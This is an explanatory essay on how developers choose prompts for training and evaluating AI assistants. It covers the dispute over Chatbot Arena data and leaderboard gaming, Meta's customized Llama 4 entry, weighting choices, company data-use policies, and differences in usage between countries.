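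Some developers can match the Arena's usage better than others, because each company receives the prompts that visitors send to its own models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. The Arena's operators objected that open models have 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% they attribute to the paper. Much of the disagreement is about definitions, because the paper's figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models and excludes open-weight ones such as Llama. The two groups together come to 38.6%.

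### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also disputes the training result. It points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a language model, with no human votes, and says the experiment therefore does not support a claim about Chatbot Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had argued that ArenaHard was a reasonable substitute because its results have a 98.6% correlation with rankings from human votes.

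The operators are right about what the experiment measured. A correlation across existing models may not hold for a model just trained on Arena data, since that training could improve its results with GPT-4o as the judge more than its results with visitors. But the operators' reply gives no evidence that Arena data would fail to raise a live score. Neither side has published a direct test, which would involve entering the three models on the site and counting the votes. The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the 112% figure and attributes it to ArenaHard.

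The two sides also disagree about private testing, which lets a developer aim at the leaderboard without changing its training prompts. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the Arena before the release of Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best one benefits both from finding the variant that visitors really prefer and from lucky votes.

The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that the paper's simulation mixes these two effects and that its result depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose. LMArena estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which on the Arena's scale means winning about 52% of votes instead of 50%. The paper's own estimates of the gain vary, with one passage giving about 100 points from ten variants and another about 50 points from twenty.

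Real differences between model variants can affect scores more than luck does. Cohere entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that did well on different benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, with nine other models between them, although their confidence intervals just overlapped. LMArena says that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. The best variant for Arena visitors may not be the best for other users, so the earlier question about prompt selection comes up again.

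First place can depend on a handful of votes. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for the fewest changes that would put a different model on top. Reversing three of 57,477 Arena votes was enough. They chose the most influential votes, and changing votes at random barely affected the ranking. Changing the order beyond the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average. A developer that adjusts its prompts to move from second place to first may be chasing a difference that the votes can't establish.

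### Meta's experimental Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download. In its announcement, Meta reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but Meta had not released it.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes, with the prompts and answers. It said in a statement, reproduced on Willison's blog (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also changed its policies and added the standard, downloadable version to the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the customized model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and that the standard version ranked 32nd.

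Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name. But readers had no notice that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

On Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from many benchmarks, the standard model ranked 15th of 101 at its release. Arena ranks aren't directly comparable because the two lists contain different models, but a version of Maverick moved up about thirty places on the Arena after Meta adapted it to voters' tastes. The published evidence concerns the style of the answers, and Meta hasn't said which prompts it used, so it's unclear whether Arena prompts contributed. A developer could probably have produced much of the effect with any prompts by rewarding the kind of answer Arena voters prefer.

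### How the average picks the winner

Even honest scores from the same tests can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two assistants have these scores out of 100, and traffic is 80% writing, 15% coding and 5% mathematics.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 90 | 80 |
| Coding | 60 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 80 |
| Traffic-weighted average | 84 | 80 |
| Equal-weight average | 70 | 80 |

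Model A scores four points higher than Model B on the traffic-weighted average but ten points lower on the equal-weight average. Model A is the better choice for a user who mostly wants help with letters, and Model B is better for a programmer.

The choice of average also affects which prompts a developer buys next. Suppose the budget for another round of judgements could raise A's writing score by 2 points or its maths score by 10. The writing prompts would add 1.6 points to the traffic-weighted average and the maths prompts 0.5. On the equal-weight average, they would add 0.7 and 3.3 points respectively. A developer that promises its managers a higher score on one of these averages has therefore largely decided its prompt mix.

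A third way to average is by economic value, which weights each task by how often people request it and how much the work is worth. With the same traffic, B overtakes A once a good coding answer is worth more than 2.3 times as much as a good answer on either other task. Differences in hourly pay could easily justify such a ratio.

### When the mix moves

The traffic-weighted result also depends on when the traffic is measured. Model A leads only while writing makes up more than two thirds of requests. If writing fell from 80% of traffic to 60%, A's average would drop from 84 to 78 and B would take the lead.

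Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of drift on a leaderboard with four invented models and two kinds of task. They fixed each model's chance of beating each of the others on each task. One model, for example, had a 90% chance of beating a certain rival on the first task and a 20% chance on the second, so it would win most of their contests only while the first task made up more than about 43% of the votes.

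The simulation had 2,000 votes. The first 1,000 came mostly from the first task, and the mix then shifted gradually towards the second over the next 1,000. One run included all four models throughout, and in the other the rival was withdrawn at the halfway point. The two runs produced different final rankings. When the rival left early, it and one other model ranked lower than they should have, and the remaining two ranked higher. The rival's record was frozen when voters mostly asked for the task on which it lost.

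The simulation uses invented win rates, so it shows that drift can distort a ranking but not how much drift has distorted the real one. The two conditions it combines, changing prompts and the removal of models, do exist on the Arena. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and that the site had stopped regularly showing 205 of its 243 public models without listing them as retired. In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the simulation and promised to mark which models have retired.

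A prompt set matched to a leaderboard's traffic becomes outdated as that traffic changes. A set that copied the Arena's mix of languages from early 2023 would have been over 80% English, but by January 2025, 43.5% of the site's prompts were in other languages.

### What each kind of test leaves out

A test that samples user traffic has the same gaps as that traffic. The Arena limits prompts to 12,000 characters, so developers can't learn much from it about long documents. Its visitors tend to be software developers and to like puzzles. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Repeated prompts also distort the mix. Removing duplicates from about 197,000 Arena prompts shrank the collection by a fifth, so a test that keeps duplicates gives extra weight to whatever is popular that month.

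Selecting prompts from real traffic can make a test less representative of that traffic. ArenaHard contains only English prompts, and its makers chose them for difficulty, domain knowledge and problem-solving. A developer who trains towards it matches the hardest English requests on one website. T-Tech's in-house test also differs from the company's traffic, though according to a stated rule.

Tests organized by skill don't show how often anyone needs the skill. When scores are averaged, the number of tests per skill can also act as a hidden weight. Meta didn't publish a single average of Llama 3's 21 benchmarks, but in a plain average, code would count for 24% and multilinguality for under 10%, only because five of the tests cover coding and two are multilingual. A test can also be used to measure a much wider skill than it covers, as when MGSM, a set of school maths problems, was used to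 measure multilingual ability.

A test weighted by economic value needs a price for each task, and wages are the obvious source. Weighting by wages favours the work of well-paid people and leaves little room for personal use, which made up nearly three quarters of ChatGPT's messages in mid-2025. No wage is attached to helping with a recipe or a difficult letter to a relative, or to replying to someone in distress.

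Publishing the score for each task lets readers apply their own weights, which avoids much of the trouble. A software company that saw only the averages of 84 and 80 would choose model A. With the separate scores, it would see that A trails by 20 points on the one task it needs.

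## Whose uses get optimized

Two prompt sets can have the same shares of writing, coding and medicine and still come from very different people. A developer could fill the invented assistant's fifty medical prompts with questions from people in London, or from people in rural Nigeria who live hours from a hospital. The advice "go to the emergency department now" is much more useful to the first group. Whose requests end up in the set depends on who uses the product, which of their chats the company may train on, and how the developer counts them.

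### The people behind InstructGPT

InstructGPT's developers reported that about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, wrote and ranked the answers used to train the model. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, so they largely decided which requests the model was trained on.

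A customer's wishes can differ from those of the people who use the customer's product. The developers give the example of a company that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which may not be what those people want. The contractors saw only the prompt, not the product it was for. A customer's request for a message to win back people who had stopped playing a game would look like any other writing task, and contractors would probably prefer the most persuasive version.

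The customers were also a narrow group, weighted towards OpenAI's own networks, and they wrote almost entirely in English. Contractors generally skipped prompts that needed expertise they lacked, but they sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. A model trained on those judgments can learn an English speaker's idea of a good answer to a request in Urdu, so a quota for prompts in a language also needs judges who speak it.

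The developers claimed only that their method can fit a model to one particular group of people for one particular use. They said they were not claiming that the researchers, the contractors or the customers were the right source of preferences. They also doubted that a more participatory process would be enough, because no single system can suit everyone's preferences at once. They raised the options of training models that can adapt to different groups and of giving a minority's judgements more weight on text that mainly affects that minority.

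### Which chats a company may train on

No large developer can train on everything its users send. The table summarizes the terms of three companies.

| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts and APIs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Doesn't train on them unless the organization opts in |
| Anthropic | Trains on chats if the user's privacy setting allows it | Doesn't train on them by default |
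| Google | Trains on chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on | Trains on free use of its API in most countries, but not on paid use |

The OpenAI entries follow OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, the business rule also covers its education and healthcare products. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of people who had opted in. Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that a policy change reversed this default in autumn 2025. The change applies only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, according to BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*. The blog post *Does Anthropic train on your data* quotes Anthropic's privacy centre as saying that the company will not use business customers' inputs or outputs by default.

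OpenAI and Google leave temporary chats out of training even if the user has left training on. All three companies may use a conversation that a user has rated, even if that user has turned training off. In that case, Google also collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Even with training off, Anthropic may also use conversations that its safety filters flag, but only for purposes such as detecting harmful content and safety research, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

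InstructGPT's prompts came from API customers. OpenAI now trains on those customers' data only if they opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, but it trains on individual users' data unless they opt out. A prompt set matched to usage under these rules would lean towards what people ask in their own time.

The distortion depends on how much the channels differ. Suppose 30% of an assistant's requests come from business accounts and the API, and 40% of those are about code, compared with 10% of those from personal accounts. Code then makes up 19% of all requests but only 10% of the requests the company can train on.

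People may also be more likely to opt out of training, or to use a temporary chat, when the subject is sensitive. Suppose 20% of the invented assistant's ordinary requests can't be used for training, but half of the urgent medical ones can't. A random sample of 10,000 trainable prompts would contain about 31 urgent medical prompts instead of 50. The companies don't seem to have published how the chats they can't use differ from the rest, so outsiders can't tell how large this effect is.

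Prompt sets can also exclude developers by location. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed Google to use prompts sent through the free version of its API to improve its products. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, however, the stricter paid terms, which did not allow this, applied even to free use. A prompt set drawn from the free version would therefore contain nothing from developers in most of Europe.

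Privacy protections can also make careful sampling harder. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats from the user's ID before using them. Unless a company caps each person's prompts before this step, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, it may not be able to tell that 500 similar prompts came from one user.

A company can still measure traffic that it can't train on. Anthropic, for example, publishes figures on the tasks in its API traffic. To match that traffic in a prompt set, a company would have to write similar prompts or persuade customers to share theirs. OpenAI acknowledges that API customers have limited ways to shape its models to their needs. It invites them to share data, which it says will inform future evaluation and training. A hospital that keeps its patients' messages private therefore has less influence on the model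 than a shop that shares its customer emails.

### One product in four countries

A developer with full access to the chats would still find that people in different countries ask for different things. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella grouped the conversations donated by participants in each country separately. The table gives the share of each country's conversations that were personal, meaning neither work nor coursework, and the shares in some of the largest groups.

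| Country | Personal use | Large groups of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| India | 61.5% | Health and wellness (8.0%), online earning (5.7%) |
| Brazil | 63.7% | Health and wellness (9.2%), self-reflection (5.5%) |
| Nigeria | 55.0% | Current affairs (7.0%) |
| Pakistan | 55.4% | Urdu–English translation (7.2%), online earning (5.9%) |

Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group of uses in Pakistan. Self-reflection was among the top five in Brazil and outside the top 15 everywhere else. But the participants do paid tasks on the site Clickworker, which may explain much of the interest in earning money online. Three quarters of the Indian and Pakistani participants were men, while most of the Brazilians were women. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say their data can't show whether the differences between countries come from the countries themselves or from who took part.

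An English-only filter probably removes a larger share of personal conversations than of practical ones. In India, it would remove 11.4% of the conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to carry out a task and 31.3% of those in which they mainly expressed feelings or reflections. Most of this gap comes from differences in topic, and the model that sorted the conversations often applied the "expressing" label where a human reader did not.

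Ma and colleagues classed 61.1% of WildChat's Australian conversations as work-related, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global figures. In their WildChat samples from four other countries, the share was 83.8% in China, 53.0% in Canada, 51.0% in the United States and 40.9% in the United Kingdom. Since all five are above the global figure, part of the gap between Australia and that figure probably comes from who uses WildChat.

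Nearly 40% of the Australian conversations were in languages other than English. Persian made up 11.3% and Yoruba, a West African language, 3.1%. Those shares seem far too high to reflect the Australian population. A few heavy users, people connecting through Australian servers, or mistakes by the language detector could have contributed.

Only 1,288 of the 37,845 Australian conversations, or 3.4%, clearly concerned Australia itself. They included warranty disputes under Australian consumer law, university admission ranks and the tax office. Only 35 were about healthcare and 12 about immigration. A developer who filled an Australian quota with Australian subjects would miss most of what people there ask. But a model trained on other countries' prompts is most likely to go wrong on these few requests. For example, it may answer a refund question from someone in Sydney with American rules.

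### Counting messages, people or countries

Usage matching can mean several things even when everyone agrees on which usage log to match. The next table divides 10,000 prompts among the four countries, using the participant and conversation counts in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data.

| Country | By conversation | By user | By country |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4,391 | 4,449 | 2,500 |
| Nigeria | 2,177 | 1,941 | 2,500 |
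| Brazil | 1,978 | 1,965 | 2,500 |
| Pakistan | 1,454 | 1,645 | 2,500 |

The first two columns are close because people in the four countries used ChatGPT about equally often, from 143 conversations per person in Pakistan to 182 in Nigeria. Giving each country the same number of prompts cuts India's total by more than 40% and raises Pakistan's by more than 70%. It also changes the number of prompts on each topic. If Urdu–English translation kept its 7.2% share of Pakistan's prompts, the set would contain about 105 translation prompts when allocated by conversation and 180 when divided equally by country.

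Shares of messages and shares of users can differ by much more. Suppose 1,000 people in one country send 100 messages each, while 3,000 people in another send ten each because the product is expensive there or works badly in their language. A prompt set that matches usage could give the first country 77%, 25%, or half of the prompts, depending on whether the developer gives equal weight to each message, user, or country.

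Giving countries equal shares is hard to defend if every person should count the same. In the table, each Pakistani participant gets 2.7 times the weight of each Indian one. Equal shares make more sense for knowledge common to a whole country. A model may need as many examples to learn a small country's consumer law as a large one's, regardless of how many people ask about each.

None of the columns measures national usage, because the number of participants in each country depended on recruitment through Clickworker. A fourth method, weighting by population, would give India about two thirds of the prompts. The log doesn't determine which method to use, so the developer has to choose.

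### Respecting choices and protecting minorities

There is a moral argument for usage matching as well as a practical one, since it lets people's own choices determine what deserves attention, while quotas leave that to the developer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that a company's categories reflect its own view of what matters, and OpenAI's list, for example, has no category for religion.

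But usage matching respects only the choices of current users. It gives no weight to people who can't afford the product, live where the government blocks it, or gave up after a few bad answers.

French, for example, has many speakers but made up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, an open collection of about a million chatbot conversations, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). A developer who copied that share would have about 150 French prompts in a set of 10,000, spread over every kind of request. The low share probably reflects who visited an English-language site more than how many French speakers want to use a chatbot. The French government's own site, which opened in October 2024, recorded more than 300,000 visitors in sixteen months.

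A quota could give French 1,000 prompts whatever its share of the log, much as the formal methods for protecting the worst-served group would. But the developer then decides which groups to protect, and it has commercial aims. A company that earns most of its money from businesses has a reason to favour coding over religious questions, and the languages of rich countries over more widely spoken languages of poorer ones. Developers rarely explain how they choose the shares, so outsiders can't tell how often commercial aims influence them.

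Quotas can also misrepresent a minority's needs. Few of the requests in the Australian figures were about Australia. Similarly, on the French site, about 32% of prompts were about science, technology or education, and about 5% were about culture. A French quota filled with questions about French literature and food would give the model little practice at explaining chemistry in French.

Usage matching also reflects commercial aims, because a company's prices, marketing and choice of countries determine who its users are. One advantage of a published quota is that people can object to it. A share taken from usage logs looks like a measurement, even though the developer chose which channels to include and what to count.

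The case for matching usage weakens as present users differ more from the people the model is meant to serve. For T-Tech's internal model, the two groups are nearly the same, so matching prompts to traffic seems fair. For an assistant offered worldwide, they can be very different, and the case for minimum shares is much stronger.

### Public input

One way to reduce the developer's control is to let the public supply the data. The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run compar:IA for this purpose. Like Chatbot Arena, it lets visitors vote on pairs of answers to their own questions. By February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, with about 89% of the data in French.

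The site avoids one of InstructGPT's problems. The person who asks the question also judges the answers, so no contractor has to guess what they meant. Termignon and colleagues warn that some voters may not read both answers carefully, and that long, confident answers may have an advantage.

The public supplies the prompts on compar:IA, so the mix depends on who visits. The large share of science and education probably reflects its use in schools. An online platform for digital skills has added the site to its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. Visitors know that the government may publish their prompts, so they are reluctant to enter confidential or work-related material, which leaves law and healthcare thinly covered.

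Before publication, the site removes every conversation in which a model detects personal information, about 5% of the total. This protects privacy but probably removes many conversations in which people describe their own illnesses or debts. The site doesn't require an account or record users' ages or jobs, so researchers can't check which French speakers took part or correct for underrepresented groups.

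Under the licence, developers may analyse answers from proprietary models and some open ones, but may not train on them. The site offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary. If all the models appeared equally often, only about half of the pairs would contain two answers from non-proprietary models, and fewer would be usable for preference training.

The project's votes feed a public ranking of models. A study of more than 175,000 conversations found that people mainly used the site to learn, get advice, create content and look things up. About a third of the 25 people who answered a survey of data requesters were using the data to train models. But Termignon and colleagues don't report training a model on the votes, so it is unclear whether the data leads to better answers for French speakers, which is the most important question for prompt selection.

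The public could also help set the shares. A developer could show a panel of people how often the model fails at each kind of request and ask them to divide the next 10,000 prompts among those kinds. No published experiment seems to have tried this. To test it well, a developer could train one model with the panel's shares and another with its own, then ask people from several countries to judge both models' answers to their own questions. The panel would also have to include people who don't use the product, because a panel of current users would have the same gaps as their traffic.
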